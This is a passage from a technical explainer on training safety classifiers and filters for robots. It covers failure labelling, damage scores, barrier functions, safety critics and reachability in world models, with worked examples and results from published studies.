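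Suppose the arm lifts an open jar at step 40 and closes it at step 60. The monitor labels steps 0 to 39 safe and every step from 40 on a violation. At step 80, the arm is holding a closed jar, which looks just like step 80 of a run in which it closed the jar before lifting it. If the engineer copies these labels into the training data, the classifier will learn from identical images with opposite labels. The engineer can avoid this by using only the first violation as the moment of failure, or by giving the classifier the automaton's state as an additional input.

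The monitor needs no human judgement once someone has written its rules, but as Peng and colleagues point out, a "safe" label means only that the robot broke none of those rules. The monitor also requires the simulator's internal state, so a person had to score the runs when the team repeated some tasks on a physical arm. Across 12 matched settings, task success in simulation and on the physical arm correlated strongly (0.91), but the rates of safety violations barely correlated (0.09). The scoring methods differed and the scenes matched only approximately, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

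The 8,000 demonstrations released with *ManiGuard* contain only safe, successful runs. Engineers can get negative examples by running a policy under the monitor. Even policies trained on the demonstrations broke a rule in 21 to 42% of the runs in which they touched a relevant object. Between 6 and 21% of successful runs included a violation, which labels based only on task success would miss.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, replace the yes-or-no label with a measure of damage. Each object and the robot start with 100 health points and lose them through excessive force, heat, cold or contact with liquid. For mechanical damage, the program splits the contact forces on an object into two parts. *F*∥ acts along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in an impact, and *F*⊥ acts at right angles to it and represents squeezing and other sustained pressure.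 The load and the damage at each step are

load = *α* × *F*∥ + *β* × *F*⊥

damage = *Λ* × max(load − threshold, 0),

where *α* and *β* set the object's sensitivity to each kind of force, and *Λ* sets how quickly it loses health above the threshold.

In an invented example, an egg has a threshold of 5 newtons and loses 2 points per newton above it, with *α* and *β* both set to 1. If a gripper squeezes the egg with 8 newtons, the egg loses 2 × (8 − 5) = 6 points at every step. A mug with a threshold of 50 newtons would lose nothing in the same grip. A classifier trained on such labels could learn to distinguish a scratch from a break, and engineers could choose how much damage to tolerate without relabelling the recordings.

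The formulas are approximations, and someone has to set the thresholds and sensitivities for each object by hand. If the egg's threshold is too high, the program will label a grip as safe even though it would break a real egg.

Damage scores still show only when harm occurs, so engineers have to count back from it to find the actions that led to it. In one experiment, Balaji and colleagues removed every moment followed by more than 5 points of damage within eight steps, and trained a policy on the rest. They warn that such a short window can miss damage that comes later. In another version, they removed every run in which any object's health fell below 95.

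They tested the second version on a physical arm that had to shelve a cereal box and pour water near a laptop. It behaved unsafely in 15% of 20 trials, compared with 75% for a policy trained on demonstrations from people who could not see the damage scores. This suggests simulated damage can be used to identify behaviour that is also harmful in reality. But the filtered data also included demonstrations from people who *could* see the scores, so filtering may not explain the whole improvement.

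Formal rules and damage formulas are hard to apply to ordinary video because they need exact forces and positions. A vision-language model can label video without them, but the available measurements suggest that its labels need checking. If the best model tested by Tabbara and colleagues labelled 1,000 frames, 100 of them unsafe, at the error rates they measured it would correctly flag about 56 unsafe frames, miss 44, and wrongly flag about 43 safe ones. Almost half of the frames it labelled unsafe would therefore be safe. These figures are for single frames from one simulated setting, and a model that sees the frames before and after may do better. Pacaud and colleagues gave GPT-4o images from before and after each step, but they tested whether it could recognise that a step had been completed, not whether the step was safe.

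### Failures that the camera cannot see

Even perfect labels don't help if the classifier's sensors can't detect the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this problem with a robot arm and two kitchen-like tasks.

In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. An infrared camera measured the temperature, and a program labelled a moment unsafe when the wax's average brightness in the infrared image passed a fixed limit. In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The researchers labelled a moment unsafe when more than five spilled grains were visible. A touch sensor on the arm's finger could help distinguish a full bottle from an empty one.

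To measure how much each sensor reveals about the current label, the researchers estimated

*I*(*Y*;*X*) / *H*(*Y*) = 1 − *H*(*Y*|*X*) / *H*(*Y*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the sensor data, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result is 0 if the sensor reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it settles the question. The table also shows the accuracy of a simple classifier, and its *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe moments.

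| | Colour camera | Infrared or touch sensor | Both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax: uncertainty removed | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Wax: accuracy | 87% | 97% | 98% |
| Wax: balanced accuracy | 63% | 98% | 99% |
| Rice: uncertainty removed | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Rice: accuracy | 99% | 84% | 99% |
| Rice: balanced accuracy | 99% | 69% | 99% |

With the colour camera alone, the classifier is 87% accurate on the wax task, but largely because it recognises the much more common safe moments. The researchers trained one safety filter with colour images and another with both cameras, using the same infrared labels for each. The robot lifted the pan before the wax overheated in all 20 trials with the two-camera filter, but in only three with the colour-only filter.

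In the rice task, the colour camera shows a spill clearly once it has happened, but before that, a full bottle looks the same as an empty one. An engineer who labels images by counting back from the spill would therefore mark an image of a tilting full bottle unsafe and an identical image of an empty one safe. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With the touch sensor, the model made this mistake only once.

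Kim and colleagues also tried to make the robot safer when it has only a colour camera during deployment. For the wax task, they trained a world model that received only colour images but had to predict infrared images too. The resulting filter learned to prevent overheating by lifting the pan, which it did in all 20 trials, but it couldn't time the lift precisely. It usually lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures.

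For the rice task, the researchers used recorded spills to lower the probability at which the filter stops the arm. With a full bottle, the camera-only filter then allowed a spill in 14% of trials, the same as the filter with the touch sensor. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, it allowed the movement in 18% of trials, compared with 60% with the touch sensor.

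## Training the classifier on safe and unsafe examples

Once every moment has a label, a training program adjusts the classifier until its scores fit the labels. The program measures the fit with a loss, a number that grows as the fit gets worse. Suppose the classifier gives each image or state a single score *s*, where a positive score means safe.

### Two common losses

*Binary cross-entropy* is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, which Gandhi and colleagues used for their crash drone. With *s* as the difference between their network's two outputs, *P*(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*), and the loss is

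ln(1 + e^−*s*) for a safe example, and ln(1 + e^*s*) for an unsafe one.

The *hinge loss* pushes safe examples above a margin +*δ* and unsafe examples below −*δ*:

max(0, *δ* − *s*) for a safe example, and max(0, *δ* + *s*) for an unsafe one.

The table gives both losses for four invented scores, with *δ* set to 1.

| Correct label | Score | Cross-entropy | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0 |
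| Safe | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Unsafe | 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Unsafe | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The third row is a missed failure, and both losses are highest there. The score in the second row has the right sign, but it still has some loss because 0.3 is so close to zero. The hinge loss is exactly zero beyond the margin, so easy examples stop affecting training. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the scores of easy examples a little further from zero.

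A safety filter needs a score that shows how close the robot is to the safety boundary. If a drone's scores on successive images are 2.0, 1.4 and 0.8, the falling score shows that the drone is approaching the boundary, so the filter can slow it down gently. A yes-or-no classifier would label all three images "safe". The filter also needs the score to choose between replacement actions, because two actions that both count as safe may leave very different amounts of room for error.

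Neither loss guarantees that the score falls gradually. The hinge loss is zero even if every safe state scores exactly +*δ* and every unsafe state exactly −*δ*. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2022) therefore replaces the fixed margin with one that depends on distance. A safe state has to score at least its distance from the limit, and an unsafe state has to score lower the deeper it lies in the unsafe region. A safe drone 3 metres from the limit would need a score of at least 3, and one 20 centimetres away at least 0.2. This method requires a measured distance for every example, which recordings labelled only "safe" or "unsafe" don't contain.

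### When failures are rare

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 images, of which 10 are unsafe. Classifier A gives every image a score of +1. It is 99% accurate and misses every failure. Classifier B gives all 10 unsafe images a score of −1 but also gives −1 to 50 safe images, so it is only 95% accurate. A filter could use B, while A is worthless. But if the training program averages the hinge loss over all the images, it will prefer A:

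| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 95% |
| Failures missed | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hinge loss averaged over all images | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Hinge loss averaged within each class, then added | 2.00 | 0.10 |

The last row shows a simple remedy. With *N*₊ safe and *N*₋ unsafe examples, the loss becomes

(1/*N*₊) × Σ max(0, *δ* − *s*) over the safe examples + (1/*N*₋) × Σ max(0, *δ* + *s*) over the unsafe examples.

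Each unsafe image now counts 99 times as much as a safe one, and B clearly beats A. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) both average the loss this way. Tabbara and Sibai also multiply the unsafe part by 1.1 or 1.2. Dai and colleagues usually give the unsafe part extra weight too, because calling an unsafe state safe does far more harm than the reverse. Reweighting makes failures look more common than they are, so the engineer has to correct the scores before reading them as probabilities.

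*Resampling* has much the same effect, but it changes how often the program draws each class. Networks usually train on small batches of examples. If 1% of the data are unsafe, a batch of 256 contains two or three unsafe images on average, and about 8% of batches contain none. The program can instead draw half of each batch from the unsafe images. But with only 10 such images, each would appear about 13 times per batch, and the network might memorise them. If all 10 come from one crash, it may learn to recognise a particular door in those images instead of the danger.

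Adding more failures to each batch does not always help. In their navigation study, Wang and colleagues reduced the share of collision samples from 10% to 1.5%, or about four in a batch of 256, to keep collisions from dominating the training and making the robot too cautious. The low share may have been enough because the whole run before a collision counted as collision data, including the harmless driving at the start.

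Gandhi and colleagues recorded new crashes for hard negative mining, but the method also works on existing recordings. If the classifier correctly rejects 950 of 1,000 unsafe images, the next round of training draws mainly on the 50 it missed, with some of the others mixed in so that it still rejects images like them. A mislabelled image looks like a hard one, however. If someone marked a clear corridor as unsafe by mistake, training will reuse that image in every round.

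### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is a score that the controller must not let fall too fast. The closer it is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If *B* is the score and *γ* is a positive constant, the condition is

d*B*/d*t* ≥ −*γB*.

With *γ* = 1 per second, a score of 2 may fall by at most 2 per second, and a score of 0.5 by at most 0.5 per second. If a robot starts with a positive score *B*(0) and always satisfies this condition, its score after *t* seconds is at least *B*(0) × e^−*γt*, which never reaches zero.

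A score only qualifies if at least one available action satisfies the condition in every state where *B* is zero or more. The distance to a wall doesn't qualify. If a drone is one metre from the wall and flying towards it at 3 m/s, the distance falls by 3 metres per second at that moment, whatever the drone does, although the condition allows only 1. A score that accounts for braking works better:

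*B* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*),

where *d* is the distance, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest deceleration. With *a* = 4 m/s², a drone one metre from the wall scores +0.5 at 2 m/s and −0.125 at 3 m/s. Under full braking, the remaining distance and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so *B* stays constant and the condition holds. The score is negative exactly when the drone is in a doomed state.

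Of all the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy proposed. For many robots, finding that action is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

Nobody can write down such a formula for a camera image or a crowded room, so researchers train a network to supply *B*. Safe samples push the score up and unsafe samples push it down, usually through the hinge loss. A third part of the loss enforces the condition on how fast the score may fall. For each recorded safe step, it adds

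max(0, *ε* − (d*B*/d*t* + *γB*)),

where *ε* is a small margin. Suppose the score is 0.5 and falls at 0.8 per second, *γ* is 1 and *ε* is 0.02. The step then adds 0.02 − (−0.8 + 0.5) = 0.32 to the loss, and training makes the score decline less steeply along that path. Calculating d*B*/d*t* requires a model of how the robot moves, which Tabbara and Sibai train on the same recordings. In a task with camera images, they also use the recorded failures here. A step into an unsafe state should *violate* the condition, and the loss penalises the network if it doesn't.

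Yu and colleagues argue that applying the third part to every recorded safe action is a mistake. The condition only requires that *some* action keeps the score from falling too fast, and a recorded action may not be one that does. For example, a person steering a robot may pass a pedestrian closely one time and widely the next, and the close pass may let the score fall too fast. They therefore train a second network to propose the safest action in each state and apply the condition to that action.

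### Training with and without recorded failures

Researchers have also trained barrier functions without any failure data. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) draw a small ball around every state that an expert visited, then scatter artificial unsafe samples through a thin layer just outside these balls. The network has to give the expert's states positive scores and the artificial samples negative ones.

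If a safe state and an artificial unsafe state lie very close together, the score has to change abruptly between them, which would undermine the method's guarantee. Robey and colleagues therefore leave a buffer zone where they don't require a positive score. They also found that the layer can cover places that are plainly safe. For example, if an expert always flies in a ring around the middle of an empty hall, the layer also marks the inside of the ring as unsafe. The researchers remove those samples when a robot starting there would have to cross the certified ring to reach any real danger.

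Robey and colleagues can prove that the robot will stay safe if they know its dynamics exactly, the score changes smoothly enough and the samples are dense enough. Density is the hardest requirement. If the samples must be a tenth of the region's width apart, covering the region takes roughly 100 samples in two dimensions and a million in six. The researchers verified every condition for a two-dimensional example and also tested the method on a six-dimensional simulation of two aircraft.

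Even with perfect coverage, this boundary shows where the expert chose to stop rather than where the danger begins. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, take their unsafe examples from a robot that is learning to imitate the expert. They label all of the expert's states safe and all of the learner's states unsafe. Many of the unsafe labels must be wrong, because the learner spends more time in safe states as it improves.

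The barrier condition still seems to help. Vishwakarma and colleagues trained their systems in simulation and tested each one 20 times on a physical robot, across four obstacle arrangements. Without the condition, two imitation methods collided in 10 and 6 of the 20 trials, and neither reached the goal. With the condition, neither method collided. One reached the goal in 13 trials, but the other did so only once, so its lack of collisions is little evidence that it could do useful work. The researchers warn that their method may reject safe behaviour that the expert did not show.

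Yu and colleagues used staged failures. They drove a wheeled robot around pedestrians by hand for 40 minutes, of which about 25 minutes consisted of deliberate failures. The robot's speed limit was 0.22 m/s. In their method, only the moment of collision counts as unsafe, and the nine steps before it, or 1.35 seconds, start without a label. The training program labels them itself:

1. It first trains the networks on the labelled states alone, for a tenth of the total number of training steps.
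2. For each unlabelled state, the second network proposes the safest action it can find, and a model of the robot predicts the next state.
3. The program labels the original state safe if the predicted state has a positive score and resembles the training data. Otherwise it labels the state unsafe.

Like restarting a simulator before a fall, this method checks whether the robot could still have escaped, but it uses a prediction instead of a trial. Because the classifier helps produce its own labels, its errors can reinforce themselves. Requiring the predicted state to look familiar is meant to limit this, and learning in simulation was noticeably slower without this requirement.

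On the physical robot, the method succeeded in 28 of 30 runs (93.3%), compared with 46.7% for a standard barrier function. But the two systems differ in more than their use of unlabelled data, so the result doesn't show how much the extra labels contributed. The best of the three conventional navigation systems succeeded in 86.7% of runs, two fewer successes than the new method. Yu and colleagues say that all of their method's failures involved pedestrians who moved in ways that the training data didn't cover.

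### States that the robot never visited

No set of recordings covers every state, and a network may give a high score to a state unlike any in its training data. An engineer can label such states unsafe or just lower their scores.

Tabbara and Sibai take the second approach. For each recorded safe state, their program samples random actions and predicts the state that each would lead to. If these predicted states have scores *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on, the program adds the following term to the loss:

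*τ* × ln(e^(*B*₁/*τ*) + e^(*B*₂/*τ*) + …).

This is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it mainly lowers the highest scores. If *τ* is 0.7 and two predicted states score 1 and 0, the first receives 81% of the downward push. The other parts of the loss keep the scores of recorded safe states high, so unfamiliar states end up with lower scores than familiar ones even though no one labeled them unsafe.

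To test the alternative, Tabbara and Sibai labelled every one of these predicted states unsafe. A robot doesn't move far in one step, so many of the new unsafe states were right next to recorded safe ones. If the same state is labelled once as safe and once as unsafe, with *δ* = 1, a score of 0.5 gives a total hinge loss of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and a score of −0.5 gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Every score between −1 and 1 gives the same total, so the conflicting labels don't push the classifier toward any particular score in that range.

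The researchers compared the approaches on two simulated robots, Swimmer and Hopper, which have to move forward quickly without exceeding a speed limit. The cost is the number of time steps above the limit divided by 20, and they count a cost below 1 as safe. The table shows averages over five controllers. It also includes an earlier method that labels a predicted state unsafe only if a policy trained to imitate the recordings would be unlikely to choose the action leading to it.

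| Filter | Swimmer | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard barrier function | 2.34 | 0.39 |
| Results of unlikely actions labelled unsafe | 5.10 | 2.23 |
| All predicted states labelled unsafe, medium network | 6.92 | 1.02 |
| All predicted states labelled unsafe, large network | 6.63 | 1.90 |
| Scores of predicted states lowered | 0.59 | 0.31 |

With blanket unsafe labels and the medium network, Swimmer spent about 138 steps per run above the limit, compared with 30 without any filter, even though the filter was supposed to be extremely cautious. The filter probably failed because it relies on how the score changes from one state to the next, and conflicting labels make those changes meaningless. A larger network did not solve the problem.

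The averages don't show how the results varied between controllers. With one of the five, blanket labels reduced the cost on both robots. Tabbara and Sibai also chose the best settings for each trained model before reporting the results, which may make their method look better than it is. The most informative comparison is with the standard barrier function, which they trained in the same way apart from the added term. Adding the term reduced the cost from 2.34 to 0.59 on Swimmer, but only from 0.39 to 0.31 on Hopper.

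Safety filters also made the policy reach its goal less often in a simulated navigation task with camera images. Without a filter, a policy that imitated the recordings reached its goal in 98% of runs and collided in 36%. With the standard barrier function, it reached the goal in 68% and collided in 6%. With the lowered scores, it reached the goal in 86% of 50 runs and never collided.

### Keeping failures out of what the robot imitates

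In the navigation study by Wang and colleagues, the robot collided least when recorded collisions were used to train its value estimate, which predicts how well things will go after an action, but not its policy.

The value estimate learns from a reward for reaching the goal, a small reward at each step for progress towards it, and a penalty for collisions. Training passes the penalty backwards, so that states leading to a collision also receive low values. The policy then imitates successful runs, weighting each action by e^*A*, where *A* is how much better the action is than the expected outcome in that situation. If *A* is 0.7, the weight is about 2, and if *A* is −0.7, it is about 0.5. If a driver squeezed successfully through a narrow gap where other runs ended in collisions, the policy will copy that manoeuvre less than a wide turn around the gap.

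This formula also suggests why simply mixing the data fails. An exponential is never zero, so an action that led to a collision still receives some weight. Even when *A* is −2, the policy imitates the action with a weight of 0.14.

The table breaks down the collision rates of the four training methods by simulated room and adds the overall success rate.

| Training method | Room used for training data | Second room | Third room | Goal reached, all rooms |
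|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successes only | 5.3% | 3.3% | 30.7% | 82.2% |
| Value estimate, successes only | 6.0% | 3.6% | 27.4% | 83.3% |
| Value estimate, collisions mixed in | 7.2% | 4.8% | 32.4% | 80.8% |
| Value estimate, collisions kept separate | 4.7% | 2.7% | 25.3% | 85.3% |

The same methods ranked best and worst in all three rooms, which makes the result somewhat more credible. But in the third room, even the best policy (with separate collisions) still collided in 25.3 ± 1.9% of its runs, and that range overlaps with the 27.4 ± 2.7% for the second best (with successes only).

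Wang and colleagues also tested the policies, without retraining them, on a wheeled robot in three indoor settings and on a four-legged robot in a fourth. The policy that kept collisions separate reached its goals without hitting anything, and the legged robot also avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly. The other policies collided or got stuck. They show the robots' routes but don't report the number of attempts, so it is unclear how reliable the policy is outside simulation.

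Separation should matter even more for staged failures, because the operator may be steering into an obstacle on purpose. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by not training the robot to imitate the operator. At each step, their program samples possible actions, discards those whose predicted outcome is unsafe or unfamiliar, and picks the remaining one that best serves the goal. If none remains, it reports that it found no safe action.

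## Predicting failure early enough to prevent it

A classifier that recognises a spill only once the sweets are on the table can't prevent it. Labelling a fixed number of frames before each failure as unsafe gives an earlier warning, but doesn't account for how early each failure becomes unavoidable. Two other methods carry the failure label back one time step at a time. A safety critic estimates how likely a given policy is to fail later, while reachability analysis determines whether any available action could still prevent the failure.

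### Safety critics

A *safety critic* is a network that estimates the discounted probability that a given policy will fail later if the robot takes a particular action now. Let *c* be 1 if the robot has already failed and 0 if it hasn't. The critic's estimate *Q* should satisfy

*Q* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *γ* × E[*Q*′],

where *Q*′ is the estimate for the next state and the next action, E is the average over everything that might happen next, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. After a failure, *Q* is 1. Before one, it is the average risk at the next step, multiplied by *γ*.

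Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall through states A, B and C and crashes in state D. With *γ* = 0.8, the values are

- D: 1
- C: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- B: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- A: 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512.

Only D needs a label. To train the critic, a program takes a recorded step, calculates the right-hand side of the equation from the critic's current estimates, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. At first, only the crash has a reliably high value. Training then raises the value of C, which raises the value of B, and so on back through the recording.

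A filter built on the critic blocks any action whose *Q* exceeds a threshold *ε*. A crash that is certain to happen in *n* steps has a value of *γ*ⁿ, so *γ* and *ε* together determine how early the filter acts. With *γ* = 0.8 and *ε* = 0.3, it blocks an action that is certain to cause a crash in five steps (0.33) but not in six (0.26). *Q* also combines likelihood with time, so a value of 0.64 can mean a certain crash in two steps or an 80% chance of a crash in the next step.

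### How staged crashes mislead a critic

In staged recordings, the drone may hit the wall every time. A critic trained only on these recordings gives state A a risk of 0.512, even if the drone still has plenty of room to turn there. With a discount factor *γ* closer to 1, the critic also overestimates the risk at take-off. If *γ* is 0.99 and each flight lasts 50 steps, it gives the starting point a risk of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so a filter with a threshold of 0.3 would always block take-off.

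The critic hasn't made a mistake, because 0.61 is the correct value for a policy that always crashes. But nobody intends to deploy that policy. Suppose the deployed policy flies forward in A and B but turns away in C nine times out of ten, and that turning away is perfectly safe. The average risk in C is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the lower value carries back to the earlier states:

| State | Risk if the drone always flies forward | Risk under the deployed policy |
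|---|---|---|
| A | 0.512 | 0.051 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.064 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| D (crash) | 1 | 1 |

The risk of flying forward in C is still 0.8, so a filter would still block that action. It would no longer block the harmless approach to C.

Part of the correction is to calculate *Q*′ with the action that the deployed policy would choose next, instead of the recorded one. The staged recordings remain useful because an action has the same physical effect however it was chosen. But if the drone always flies forward from C in the recordings, they don't show what happens when it turns, and the network's estimate for turning is a guess. The engineer therefore also needs to record the deployed policy and keep updating the critic on the new data. An overly cautious filter can slow this down by keeping the drone away from the states where the critic is wrong.

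### Recovery RL: staged failures before practice

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used staged failures to make a robot's later practice safer. Their system has a task policy, which learns only to complete the task, and a recovery policy, which picks actions that the safety critic considers low-risk. It works as follows:

1. A script makes the robot fail in various ways, and the researchers train the critic and the recovery policy on the recordings.
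2. The robot starts practising its task. At each step, the task policy proposes an action.
3. If the critic's estimate for that action is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.
4. After each step, the program updates the critic on the new data. It estimates the risk of the two policies working together, because that combination is what controls the robot.

If the task policy proposes "forward" during training and the recovery policy brakes instead, the program records the outcome as though "forward" had caused it. The task policy can then learn that proposing "forward" in that state makes no progress. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

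The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks. Three involve steering a point around obstacles on a plane, and a fourth uses a maze that the robot sees only as images. In the other two, a gripper must lift a red block from among others without toppling any, and in one of these it must also avoid a second, moving arm. For the navigation tasks, the script placed the robot at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, it guided the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to the commands once it was close, which made toppling likely. The recordings contained 8,000 to 20,000 steps per task, and 2% to 17% of them showed a failure.

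Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to failures over all of training, adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the best of five earlier methods. Most of those methods used the same critic, trained on the same staged failures, but trained a single policy both to pursue the task and to avoid risk. Recovery RL's advantage therefore probably comes from separating the two goals.

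The researchers also tested Recovery RL on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, expensive arms. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They first trained the critic on 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which showed a failure. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method, but they compared it with only two alternatives and ran each method three times.

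The remaining failures had different causes in different tasks. In the simpler block task, the recovery policy was already in control in 95 to 98% of the cases where a block fell. The critic had predicted these failures, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't prevent them. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a collision happened, so the critic had failed to predict any of the collisions. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the filter could call a human supervisor where a recovery policy is hard to learn. That would help in the block task, provided the person could react in time, but not with the surgical robot.

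In two further experiments on the simpler block task, performance fell sharply when the researchers skipped the initial training on staged recordings, but far less when they kept that training and stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy during practice. The pessimism of the staged data therefore seems to have done little harm in this task. One reason may be that the program already calculated *Q*′ with the current policy's actions. Another may be that only 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps showed a failure, so the recordings also contained many harmless movements near the blocks.

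The system still performed well when the researchers reduced the number of recorded steps from 20,000 to 1,000, but got worse below that. If the smaller set had the same share of failures, only about 18 of its steps showed one. This is encouraging for anyone who has to pay for staged failures, although the result comes from one simulated task. The experiments also don't show how much the failures themselves helped, because the researchers removed failures and harmless steps together.

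### Reachability: asking whether any action still helps

A safety critic's estimates change with the policy, but whether a state is doomed depends only on what the robot is able to do. *Reachability analysis* calculates this directly. It starts with a margin *l*, which is positive in safe states and negative in the failure set. The value of a state is

*V* = min(*l*, max *V*′),

where the maximum covers the states that the robot could reach with each available action. *V* is the worst margin that the robot will ever experience if it always does its best to stay safe. A negative *V* therefore means that the state is doomed or has already failed.

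Take the same four states, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and −1. If the drone can only fly forward, the −1 carries back unchanged to all of them. Now add a side corridor that the drone can enter from B but not from C, where it is too close to the wall to turn. Inside the corridor the drone can hover safely with a margin of 2, so the corridor's value is 2. The calculation becomes

- C: min(1, −1) = −1
- B: min(2, max(−1, 2)) = 2
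- A: min(3, 2) = 2.

| State | Margin | *V* without the side corridor | *V* with the side corridor | Critic's risk if the drone always flies forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.512 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.64 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| D (crash) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In the corridor example, only C is doomed. Even if the drone crashed in every recording, A and B no longer look dangerous, because the maximum takes the best action rather than the recorded one. A safety critic would draw the same boundary if its *Q*′ always used the least risky next action, which would give A and B a risk of zero and leave C at 0.8.

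The equation has a technical flaw. For the hovering drone it reads *V* = min(2, *V*), which is true of any number up to 2. Researchers therefore usually solve a discounted version:

*V* = (1 − *γ*) × *l* + *γ* × min(*l*, max *V*′).

For any *γ* below 1, the hovering drone's value must now be 2. But *γ* has to be very close to 1, or distant failures have too little effect on the value. If we remove the side corridor and set *γ* to 0.8, C scores −0.6, B −0.08 and A +0.54, although the drone can't avoid the crash from any of them. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.9999, which keeps all three values close to −1.

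Unlike the safety critic, reachability analysis needs a model of where each action leads, because it takes the maximum over every action, including those that nobody recorded. Traditional methods use equations of motion and calculate *V* at every point of a grid, so they cannot handle camera images or anything as hard to model as an open bag of sweets.

### Reachability inside a world model

The *latent safety filter* developed by Nakamura and colleagues replaces the equations of motion with a world model. "Latent" refers to the compressed state that the world model computes from camera images. Building the filter takes three stages of training:

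1. The world model learns from recordings of the robot's observations and actions to predict the next compressed state.
2. A failure classifier learns from labelled observations, using a hinge loss, and its score serves as the margin *l*.
3. A reinforcement learning program starts from a recorded observation and tries out actions inside the world model. It learns the value *V* and a safety policy that chooses the action with the highest value.

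The third stage takes place entirely in the world model, so the robot can practise avoiding spills without causing more. When the filter runs on the robot, it predicts the state that would follow the proposed action. If the value of that state is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

The researchers first tested this on a problem they could also solve exactly. A simulated car drives at 1 m/s, can go straight or turn at a fixed rate, and has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The world model learned from images of 2,000 random drives. The filter misclassified about 1.4% of the states where a collision was unavoidable as safe, and about 2.7% of the other states as unsafe. In another test, the car started from 250 states in which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle. The filter's safety policy avoided it from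 240 of them, and a policy that received the car's exact position did so from 246. At least in this simple setting, the policy that used images did almost as well as the one that received the exact position.

They then trained another world model on drives in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter marked states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right, because the calculation couldn't include an escape that was missing from the recordings. Similarly, if an operator staging failures steers into the wall from every position and never swerves away at the last moment, the world model learns how crashes happen but not how to avoid them. The recordings should therefore include escapes from dangerous positions as well as failures.

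### Toppled blocks and the choice of threshold

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. In one recorded failure, the classifier correctly gave a negative score only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

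The arm's policy had learned the task by trial and error, with a penalty for toppling a red block. The world model and the classifier learned from this policy's attempts and from 200 human demonstrations, some of them unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with a safety critic that used the same world model and failure classifier. They tested each version from 50 starting positions.

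| Filter | Green block lifted safely | A red block fell | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced the number of runs with a fallen block from 18 to 10, and the arm could still finish its task. With only 50 runs per condition, a difference this large would occur roughly one time in ten even if the filter had no effect. Even with the filter, a block fell in one run in five, which is too often for fragile objects.

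Halving the critic's threshold made it almost useless, because in 70% of runs the arm toppled nothing but also failed to lift the block. The researchers conclude that the critic is extremely sensitive to this setting. A possible explanation is that halving the threshold makes the filter react about ln 2 / ln(1/*γ*) steps earlier to failures that are certain to happen. That is only three steps for *γ* = 0.8 but 69 steps for *γ* = 0.99.

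However, the table doesn't show that the latent filter is less sensitive to the threshold, because the researchers tested it at only one, 0.4. In theory the right threshold is zero, but they raised it to allow for errors and delays. In a similar block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues had relatively few failures with their safety critic over a range of thresholds. Their settings for different tasks correspond to reacting between two and eight steps before a failure that was certain to happen. Sensitivity to the threshold may therefore depend on the discount factor and the recovery policy as much as on the type of filter.

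The comparison also provides little evidence about the problem with staged crashes. Nakamura and colleagues trained the critic on the actions of a policy that minimises risk, so the critic's values already apply to a robot that tries to stay safe.

### Preventing spills on a real robot

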